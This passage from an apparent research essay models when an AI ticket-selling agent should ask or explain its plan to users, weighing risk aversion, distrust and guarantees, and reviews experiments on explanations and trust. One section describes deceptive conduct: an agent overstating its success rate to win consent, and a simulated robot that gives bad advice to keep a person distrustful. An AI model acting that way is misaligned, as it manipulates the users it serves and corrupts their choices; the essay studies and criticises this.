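|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe plan at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Explains at once | 90 − 5 = 85 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 55 + 30w |
| Asks, then explains only to someone like Ana | 90 − 1 − 5 = 84 | 60 − 1 = 59 | 59 + 25w |

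Asking is worth more than the safe plan when 59 + 25w > 60, or w > 0.04. Explaining at once is worth more than asking when 55 + 30w > 59 + 25w, or w > 0.8. The agent should therefore take the safe plan if w is below 0.04, explain at once if it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If both types are equally likely, the safe plan is worth $60, explaining at once is worth $70, and asking is worth $71.50.

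Asking is best over such a wide range that the agent needs only a rough estimate of w. The gain from asking is modest, however. At most, when w is one sixth, asking is worth about 3.17 dollars more than either of the other options.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Take the safe plan if w is below | Explain at once if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.04 | 0.80 |
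| The question costs 3 dollars | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| The answer is misleading 10 percent of the time | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| The answer is misleading 40 percent of the time | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The explanation convinces only half of the people like Ana | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The person has ten tickets to sell | 0.003 | 0.80 |

If asking a question costs more than about $4.17, the agent should never ask, because the question then costs nearly as much as the explanation it might make unnecessary.

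The accuracy of the answer matters just as much. When 10 percent of people give a misleading answer, the agent sometimes wastes an explanation on someone like Ben and sometimes gives up on someone like Ana. When 40 percent do, the question isn't worth asking at any value of w, even if it costs only 1 dollar. Choices between lotteries are noisy enough that a single quick question might be this uninformative.

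If explanations fail half the time, both asking and explaining are worth less, so the agent should choose the safe plan more often. The upper limit stays at 0.8, even when the person has ten tickets, because the choice between asking and explaining at once depends only on whether it is worth 1 dollar to avoid a 1 − w chance of wasting 5. With ten tickets, though, Ana gains 300 dollars from a single explanation, so the agent should almost never go straight to the safe plan. This assumes that Ben's answer holds for all ten tickets, which is reasonable for similar sales at similar prices but not for the sale of a house.

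The calculation also assumes that everyone is like Ana or like Ben. A person with Ana's belief and Ben's risk aversion would refuse even after an explanation, so the agent should count her with Ben. A person with a belief of 0.7 and a = 0.5 would accept after an explanation, so the agent should count her with Ana, although the plan is worth only 81 dollars to her. So w is, strictly, the probability that the person would accept if she believed the true odds.

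So the agent can ask her whether she would prefer 60 dollars for certain or a draw from the bag with 90 winning balls, without measuring her risk aversion precisely. If she prefers the bag, an explanation may well change her mind, but if she prefers the money, an accurate account of the agent's record should not. The question would still misclassify someone like Leo, who accepts the bag but refuses the agent because he hates being let down or dislikes unknown odds. Explanations often fail in a group with many people like Leo, as in the table's fifth row.

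### An explanation that turns a yes into a no

The calculation starts from a refusal, but a person may also accept a plan for a bad reason. Suppose a user is as risk-averse as Ben and thinks the agent has a 0.98 chance of making the sale. She accepts because her threshold is 0.95. If the agent tells her the true figure is 0.9, she rightly refuses. At 0.9 the plan is worth about 35 dollars to her, so the correction saves her the equivalent of 25 dollars, five times what it costs.

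Training that rewarded an agent for accepted plans would teach it to keep quiet in this case. Model reconciliation has a similar flaw if the agent applies it literally. In the algorithm of Chakraborti and colleagues, every correction is true to the robot's own model, since it either removes a fact that isn't in that model or adds one that is. But the algorithm finds the smallest explanation that makes the plan seem best, and this user already thinks it is best, so the agent would say nothing. An agent meant to help its users choose well has to correct errors that favour its plan as well as errors that count against it.

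### Changing the stakes

No truthful account of the agent's competence can persuade Ben to accept the original plan, but a different plan can. Suppose the agent's provider promises him 1 dollar if the ticket doesn't sell. The expected utility of the risky plan is then

0.9 × 100^0.1 + 0.1 × 1^0.1 ≈ 1.526

The utility of 60 dollars is about 1.506, so Ben accepts. The promise costs the provider 10 cents on average and raises the plan's value to Ben from 35 dollars to about 69. He would accept even if the provider promised only 11 cents on failure.

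Such a small sum probably wouldn't persuade a real person. It persuades Ben because power utility is very steep near zero when a is small. The first dollar gives him 63 percent of the utility of 100 dollars. Another person, whose utility is simply the amount of money she receives, might also value the original plan at 35 dollars because she has a risk function like those in Buchak's theory. If the provider guarantees her y dollars on failure, the plan is worth about 35 + 0.65y dollars to her, and she accepts only when y is above about 38. Both make the same choice about the original plan, but she needs a guarantee several hundred times as large as Ben's. An agent should therefore find out what guarantee a person needs by offering different amounts, not by calculating it from a fitted value of a.

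The larger guarantee may still be affordable. It costs the provider a little under 4 dollars per ticket on average, and the plan brings in 30 dollars more than the dealer would. A company whose agent sells thousands of tickets can bear the occasional loss much more easily than someone with one ticket.

A guarantee would also persuade Ana, without any explanation. At her belief of 0.5, the plan with a guarantee of y dollars is worth 50 + 0.5y to her, so she accepts once y is above 20. She expects the provider to pay half the time, but it pays only one time in ten, at an average cost of 2 dollars, which is less than the 5 dollars an explanation costs. A guarantee of 40 dollars would satisfy all three people, and the agent wouldn't need to know why any of them had refused. But Ana would go on underestimating the agent until she had seen it make some sales.

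### Respecting or correcting caution

If nobody offers a guarantee, Ben gives up 30 dollars on average by selling to the dealer. Whether the agent should accept that choice or press him to be bolder depends on how much his attitude to risk deserves respect.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give several reasons for an agent to adopt its user's attitude to risk. An agent that writes messages and arranges meetings in its user's name misrepresents a cautious user if it takes chances she would not. Sharing the user's attitude may also help the working relationship, since a cautious user may not trust a bold agent and a bold user may lose patience with a timid one. Another reason is that people may care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client's caution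 is only a means of getting money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has done something she objects to even though she is richer.

They contrast this kind of agent, which they call a proxy, with an off-the-shelf tool. The developer of a tool decides how much risk it takes, and users choose from a short menu, as many employees do with retirement funds. They reproduce an investment firm's hypothetical figures for 10,000 dollars invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about 390,000 dollars and never lost more than 14 percent. An aggressive one grew to about 892,000 dollars but at one point lost 44 percent. A menu like this lets cautious people choose less risk and shows them the returns they give up by doing so.

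One objection to deference is that people's preferences about risk are often inconsistent, so it is unclear which the agent should follow. Someone who makes the safe choice in every investment will almost certainly retire with less money, and she may be just as cautious about her retirement savings as about each investment. Clatterbuck and colleagues also discuss a coin flip that pays 1,000 dollars on heads and costs 750 on tails. Many people would refuse one flip but be more willing to accept a hundred. Each flip gains 125 dollars on average, and the chance of losing money over a hundred flips is only about 7 percent.

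Ben would face the same conflict if he had a hundred tickets. If he decided on each ticket separately, he would sell them all to the dealer for 6,000 dollars. The agent would bring in about 9,000, and its chance of selling fewer than 60 tickets is negligible. Even with a = 0.1, Ben prefers the agent's plan for the whole batch, so an agent that deferred to his answer about each ticket would cost him about 3,000 dollars by his own preferences. This is a reason to show Ben the totals and ask again, not to overrule him. With only one ticket, there is no larger total to consider, and he would still prefer the dealer.

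Clatterbuck and colleagues respond to inconsistency mainly by aiming for less precision. They advise against fitting a precise formula to choices between hypothetical lotteries, and prefer to start from what people say about their general willingness to take risks. The agent can then refine this picture over time. For example, after a bad result that had a 20 percent chance of happening, it might ask, "Do you still want us to make decisions like these?" This approach seems sensible because lottery choices predict other behaviour poorly. But general questionnaires also predict particular gambles poorly, so it may not tell the agent much about one ticket.

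A second objection is that agents could harm other people. A reckless user's agent could put strangers at risk, but so could a cautious user's. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe someone so anxious not to be late that her self-driving car goes 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. The car acts on her aversion to being late by endangering everyone on the road. Agents could also change how much risk other people have to accept. If many agents that take large risks enter a market, cautious people may have to take bigger risks to keep up, much as a careful driver has to speed when the surrounding traffic does.

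They answer that the agent should defer to the user's attitude to risk, within limits. Developers would rule out attitudes that are unreasonable or dangerous to others, and might allow less risk when the stakes are high. This reply deals well with the speeding car, though someone still has to decide what counts as unreasonable. It gives no reason to override Ben, because he bears the whole cost of selling to the dealer and his caution puts nobody else in danger. If he were selling the ticket for his sister, the agent would have to consider her attitude to risk too.

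Sometimes an agent has to act before it can ask. Buchak proposes that anyone who decides for a person whose risk attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but she doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

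Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that the two mistakes are so different. A client whose adviser is too cautious has lost a chance of something she values, and treating this as less serious than an actual loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk. The ticket example supports their doubt. The safe plan costs someone like Ana 30 dollars, and the risky plan costs someone like Ben the equivalent of 25. If only those costs mattered, an agent that couldn't ask should choose the risky plan whenever it thinks more than about 45 percent of its users are like Ana. Buchak's rule is more persuasive when the possible loss is serious or permanent, as in a car crash, or when the user could reasonably complain that nobody consulted her. When a question costs only 1 dollar, the agent can usually avoid the problem by asking.

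### When trust is only a means

An agent that models its user's trust can also use that model against her. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati warn in the preface to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) that a machine that can represent what people think of it can also manipulate them and lie to them. They add that people are less guarded when they think such a system is just a simple tool.

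An agent that knows Ben's threshold is 95 percent could get his consent just by claiming a success rate of 96 percent. He would then accept a plan worth $35 to him instead of one worth $60.

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, showed in simulation that a robot can end up deceiving a person without anyone intending it. In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats, and at each site the robot recommends whether to put on heavy protective gear. Trust follows a Beta distribution, in which a wrong recommendation counts twice as much as a right one. The robot is rewarded only for avoiding injury and delay.

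The robot's best policy depends on how it assumes people act when they don't trust it. In the "disuse" model, they ignore its advice and use their own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose the robot uses the reverse psychology model, trust is 0.33, and the robot is confident that there is a threat. The person wears the gear with a probability of 0.33 if the robot honestly recommends it, and 0.67 if the robot recommends going without it. The deceptive advice is better for the task. It also lowers her trust when she finds the threat, so she is more likely to do the opposite next time. Below a trust level of about one half, the robot's best policy was therefore to give bad advice and keep her distrustful.

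This did not happen under the disuse model. The person's own information was worse than the robot's, so the robot gained nothing from her distrust and did better if she listened to it.

Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for recommendations that turned out to be right. The bonus fell from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last. This bonus removed most of the deception because the robot now gained by rebuilding trust early. The robot still misled a distrustful person at the final site, where the bonus was very small and there were no later sites at which trust would be useful.

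The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Scores are negative because they measure losses, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Robot's assumption | Actual behaviour | Reward | Score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | Task and bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
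| Reverse psychology | Disuse | Task only | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | Task and bonus | −763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Disuse | Task only | −711 | 0.48 |

When people did the opposite of what the robot recommended, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points. When they ignored the recommendation instead, the deceptive strategy lowered the score by about 100 points compared with a robot that had the right model, and the bonus recovered about half of that loss. A developer who isn't sure how people behave when they distrust the robot therefore has a practical as well as an ethical reason to discourage deception.

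No people took part in this study, and probably few users reliably do the opposite of what a machine tells them. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that assumption. A robot rewarded only for the task will raise or lower a person's trust, whichever helps it do the task. Chen and colleagues modelled a robot arm that lowered people's trust for a better purpose. It deliberately dropped bottles so that people would stop it from reaching for the glass.

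What the bonus rewards also matters. Guo and colleagues attached it to recommendations that proved correct, not to how much the person said she trusted the robot. If the ticket agent's bonus depended on Ben's trust ratings, the agent would be rewarded for claiming a 96 percent success rate, at least until Ben noticed the failures. Basing the bonus on how accurately the agent states its success rate would avoid this problem.

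## What explanations changed in experiments

The calculation of when an agent should explain its plan assumed that a truthful explanation changes Ana's mind. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Some explanations raised people's trust in a machine, while others had no clear effect or made people less sure that the machine was right. People's trust ratings also often changed without a matching change in what they accepted.

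### A robot scout and protective gear

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had 160 people search a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and reported whether it was safe. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

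Someone who wears the gear after the robot has called a building safe may distrust the robot or may dislike risk. Suppose wearing the gear adds 60 seconds, and meeting danger without it forces a restart that adds 600. A risk-neutral person wears the gear when she puts the chance of danger above 60/600, or 10 percent. If she thinks the robot's "safe" reports are wrong 15 percent of the time, she wears it because she distrusts the robot. A second person thinks they are wrong only 5 percent of the time, so going without the gear would save her time on average. But she weighs each loss by its square, so she wears it too, because going without it has an expected weight of 0.05 × 600² = 18,000 and wearing it has a weight of 60² = 3,600. She would go without it only if she put the chance of danger below 1 percent.

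Each participant worked with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera, so they sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Within each set of three, one version gave no reason for its report, one described what its sensors had detected, and one stated how confident it was, for example 78 percent. The researchers report that explanations improved trust and team performance.

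The companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), reports the same result for 220 people and eight versions of the robot. Both papers have about 27 people per version and describe the same task, so the samples probably overlap, and we shouldn't count the two papers as independent confirmations.

The researchers assigned people to robots at random, so the groups should have had similar attitudes to risk on average. A list of sensor readings is also unlikely to change how much someone minds a delay. So the results are fairly good evidence that explanations changed what people believed about the robot, but they don't show why any particular person kept wearing the gear.

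The robot's stated confidence comes closer to separating the two causes. If the robot says it is 95 percent confident that a building is safe, and both people in the example believe it, the risk-neutral person leaves the gear off and the other still wears it. But a person who doubts the robot may also doubt its percentages. Because the stakes were the same for everyone, the experiment also can't show whether people would have needed more confidence when they had more to lose.

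Wang and colleagues' software can also generate messages about the odds, such as a 33 percent chance of injury without the gear, or about the stakes, such as a warning that the gear will slow the person down a little. Comparing the two would help show which kind of information changes people's minds, but the experiments used only messages about sensor readings and confidence. Guo and colleagues later used a very similar task to study deceptive robots, though only in simulation.

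### When a full explanation does worse

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which cover only why an agent did one thing instead of another. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent fetches its staff card so that it can get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

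The analysis covered 104 people. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, and learned what the system had done in each. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 with contrastive explanations and 3.5 with none. With full explanations, the medians were 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. The paper's discussion says that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but the significance test does not support this.

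The answers to another question, whether the system had done what it should, give better evidence that explanations did harm. In two of the six situations, people who had read full explanations were significantly less positive than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). A strict correction for testing six situations would require a p-value below about 0.008, so this result is only suggestive.

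Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. They may also give people more to disagree with. For example, someone who prefers shop coffee learns from the full explanation that the agent ranks the options differently, which gives her a reason to doubt that it will do what she wants.

Participants judged actions that the system had already taken. They had no plan to accept, nothing at stake and no odds to consider, so the study concerns only trust. Winikoff also cites an experiment by Kaptein and others in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, so the harm may extend to people's behavior.

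### Judging whether a plan is correct

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The language model GPT-4o wrote some of the plans, and half of those were wrong. A conventional planning program wrote the rest, which were all correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before and after finding out whether a plan worked, and they could earn a bonus by accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

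This bonus makes attitude to risk irrelevant. Accepting a correct plan counts as much as rejecting a wrong one, so a person does best to accept whenever she thinks the plan is more likely to be right than wrong. The acceptance threshold is 0.5 for both Ana and Ben, so a refusal is evidence only about whether they believe the plan is right.

People judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations and 1.52 without. The difference is significant, but with explanations, people learned whether each plan was correct before they accepted or rejected it. With the plain language-model planner, they learned this only after choosing. It is more surprising that people still misjudged 12 percent of the explained plans when they already had the answer.

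Explanations made no significant difference to trust. Whether the planner was right mattered a great deal: after people had learned whether the plans worked, trust averaged 3.85 for the plain language-model planner and 6.27 for the conventional program. With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of explanations. But we shouldn't expect accurate explanations to raise trust in a planner that is wrong half the time, because an explanation that points out a ball left in the wrong room gives people a good reason to trust the planner less.

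### Trust ratings and choices in a mushroom game

De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, measured stated trust separately from behaviour and varied the stakes. Their 211 participants played a game in which they tried to eat as many edible mushrooms as possible while avoiding poisonous ones. An AI recommended eating or avoiding each mushroom. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was 96 percent accurate in tests and once with one that was 60 percent accurate.

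One group saw no explanations. Another saw feature-importance charts, showing how much characteristics such as smell had influenced the recommendation. A third saw counterfactual examples, showing how the recommendation would have changed if the mushroom had been slightly different. The trust rating in the table is an average across the two games, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Explanation | Trust rating | Followed the accurate AI | Followed the inaccurate AI |
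|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 84 percent | 84 percent |
| Counterfactual | 4.60 | 84 percent | 81 percent |
| Feature importance | 4.98 | 93 percent | 75 percent |

Without explanations, people followed both AIs equally often. With feature-importance charts, they followed the accurate one more and the inaccurate one less. The charts raised trust ratings by a similar amount for both, even though people took less of the inaccurate AI's advice. This is probably because the charts helped people notice when a particular recommendation was weak, but also gave them a good impression of the system as a whole. The effect on ratings is less certain, because it was significant on an eight-trait scale but not on a single direct question about trust.

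In the high-stakes version, one poisonous mushroom made the player's character ill and a second killed it. In the low-stakes version, the character fell ill only after eating three. High stakes lowered trust in the inaccurate AI from 4.41 to 3.68 but had no significant effect on trust in the accurate one. If the ratings measured only how likely players thought success was, the stakes shouldn't have affected them. However, players with high stakes and the inaccurate AI were more likely to see their character die, which may have lowered their opinion of its advice.

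The stakes had no significant effect on how often people followed recommendations, but people may still have responded to the stakes. A cautious player is more likely to follow advice to avoid a mushroom and less likely to follow advice to eat one. If the AI gave both kinds of advice equally often, and high stakes made people follow "avoid" advice 10 percentage points more often and "eat" advice 10 points less often, the overall rate would stay the same. Separate results for "eat" and "avoid" advice would show whether this happened.

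At the end of each game, players said whether they would let the AI make the next decision. Fewer agreed when the stakes were high, but only with the inaccurate AI. Explanations had no significant effect on this choice. The danger was fictional, and all players received the same payment.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and reports similar gaps between ratings and behaviour. In one study, higher risk reduced people's stated trust in an AI more than it reduced their actual reliance on it. In another, the AI's errors lowered trust ratings more than they lowered reliance.

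### A penalty that should not matter

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, also used mushrooms, but their 360 participants had to choose between their own judgement and the AI's without seeing its answer. In a training phase, everyone saw feature-importance charts for five mushrooms. Half could also change a mushroom's characteristics and see how the AI's prediction changed. All participants then classified 20 new mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or delegated the decision to the AI. They gained 15 points for a correct answer and lost either 10 or 25 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

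Neither the interactive charts nor the larger penalty significantly changed how often people delegated. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

The researchers describe the larger penalty as higher risk, but it gives a risk-averse person no reason to avoid the AI. By their account of the scoring, the penalty for a wrong answer is the same whether she or the AI gives it. She should therefore delegate whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is, whatever the penalty and however much she dislikes risk. Expected utility theory would predict their finding that the penalty had no effect, so the finding is not evidence about people's attitude to risk.

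The study does show a reluctance to delegate that risk aversion can't explain. Participants decided for themselves 65 percent of the time, and about 45 percent of those answers were wrong. When they delegated, the AI was wrong about 20 percent of the time. With those error rates and the 25-point penalty, a person deciding alone loses about 3 points per mushroom, while the AI gains about 7. Participants may have underestimated the AI, overestimated themselves or wanted to keep control. Most nevertheless said at the end that they tended to trust the AI.

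### Approving an agent's actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an arrangement closer to everyday use of AI agents. Its 248 participants worked with a simulated assistant, based on the language model GPT-3.5, that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The study varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could approve or change each action, but it did not compare explanations.

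People in a pilot study had rated three of the six tasks (currency exchange, a credit card payment and a repair booking) as riskier than the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip). The assistant's plans contained mistakes for all three riskier tasks and were correct for the rest. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 percent trusted the correct plans, and the same percentage trusted the flawed ones.

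Every flawed plan was also for a riskier task, so the study can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the mistakes. Still, neither seems to have made people warier, which is worrying. Being able to read a plan in full evidently did not help them notice its flaws.

Participants who saw more risk in a task were less likely to trust the plan (correlation −0.29). But the pilot question asked how much risk people saw in relying on the assistant, and someone who doubts the assistant will give a high answer even if she is risk-neutral. The answers therefore partly measure distrust and cannot replace a measure of risk attitude.

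Of the 124 people who could approve or change each action, 114 intervened at least once. Together they replaced the assistant's proposed action with their own 445 times, about 0.6 times per task. No real money moved, and they earned only a small bonus for a correct result, so people might intervene more or less often if the assistant were using their own bank accounts.

Approval records from agents in real use would avoid that problem, but they would not show why users approved each action. A user who approves 95 percent of an agent's actions may trust it, enjoy taking risks, have little to lose or click "proceed" without reading. If she approves more calendar entries than payments, she may trust the agent less with money, or she may need more confidence when a mistake would be more serious. To separate these explanations, a company would need more data, such as her estimate of the chance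 that each action was right.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the five experiments since 2023 measured participants' attitude to risk, and in several of them that attitude should not have affected the choice. A better experiment would first measure people's attitude to risk, then offer them a safe plan and a risky one, varying the explanations and the odds separately.

1. Each participant makes several choices between sure sums and a draw from the bag with 90 winning balls.
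2. The researchers have a record of 100 attempts by the agent to sell a ticket, 90 of them successful. If a participant accepts the agent's plan, she receives the result of one attempt drawn at random, either 100 dollars or nothing.
3. The researchers divide participants at random into four groups. Two groups learn that 90 of the 100 attempts succeeded, and two do not. In each pair, one group also reads an explanation of how the agent finds buyers and whose interests it serves, without any figures.
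4. Everyone chooses between the agent's plan and a series of sure sums. The researchers pay out one choice at random.
5. Participants who don't know the odds estimate how many attempts succeeded and earn a bonus for accuracy.

The real chance of success is the same in every group, and only the information differs. The next table gives the predicted value of the plan, in dollars, for five possible causes of reluctance. In rows that include distrust, the predictions assume that people believe the chance is 0.5 without an explanation and 0.8 with one. In the other rows, they assume that people correctly believe it is 0.9.

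| Cause of reluctance | Bag with 90 winning balls | Plan, unknown odds, no explanation | Plan, unknown odds, explanation | Plan, known odds, with or without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust (a = 1) | 90 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Risk aversion (a = 0.1) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Distrust and risk aversion (a = 0.5) | 81 | 25 | 64 | 81 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 90 | 84 | 84 | 90 |
| Betrayal aversion | 90 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

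An explanation makes people value the plan more only when they have some distrust of the agent and don't know the odds. Once people know the odds, they value the plan as much as the bag, unless they have betrayal aversion. Risk-averse people who believe the agent value the plan and the bag equally from the start.

The table is based on the assumption that an explanation can change only beliefs about success, so it should have no effect on people who know the odds. If an explanation did raise the plan's value for them, it would have to work in some other way, perhaps by making a failure feel less like a betrayal or by giving participants the impression that the researchers want them to accept.

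Real groups would contain a mixture of these people, so their averages would fall between the rows. The most important test is whether explanations have a larger effect when the odds are unknown. If explanations raise the plan's value by 0.3 standard deviations when the odds are unknown and not at all when they are known, an experiment would need about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many as in the largest of the experiments above. Adjusting for each person's value for the bag would reduce the total to about 1,050 if that value had a correlation of 0.5 with their value for the plan.
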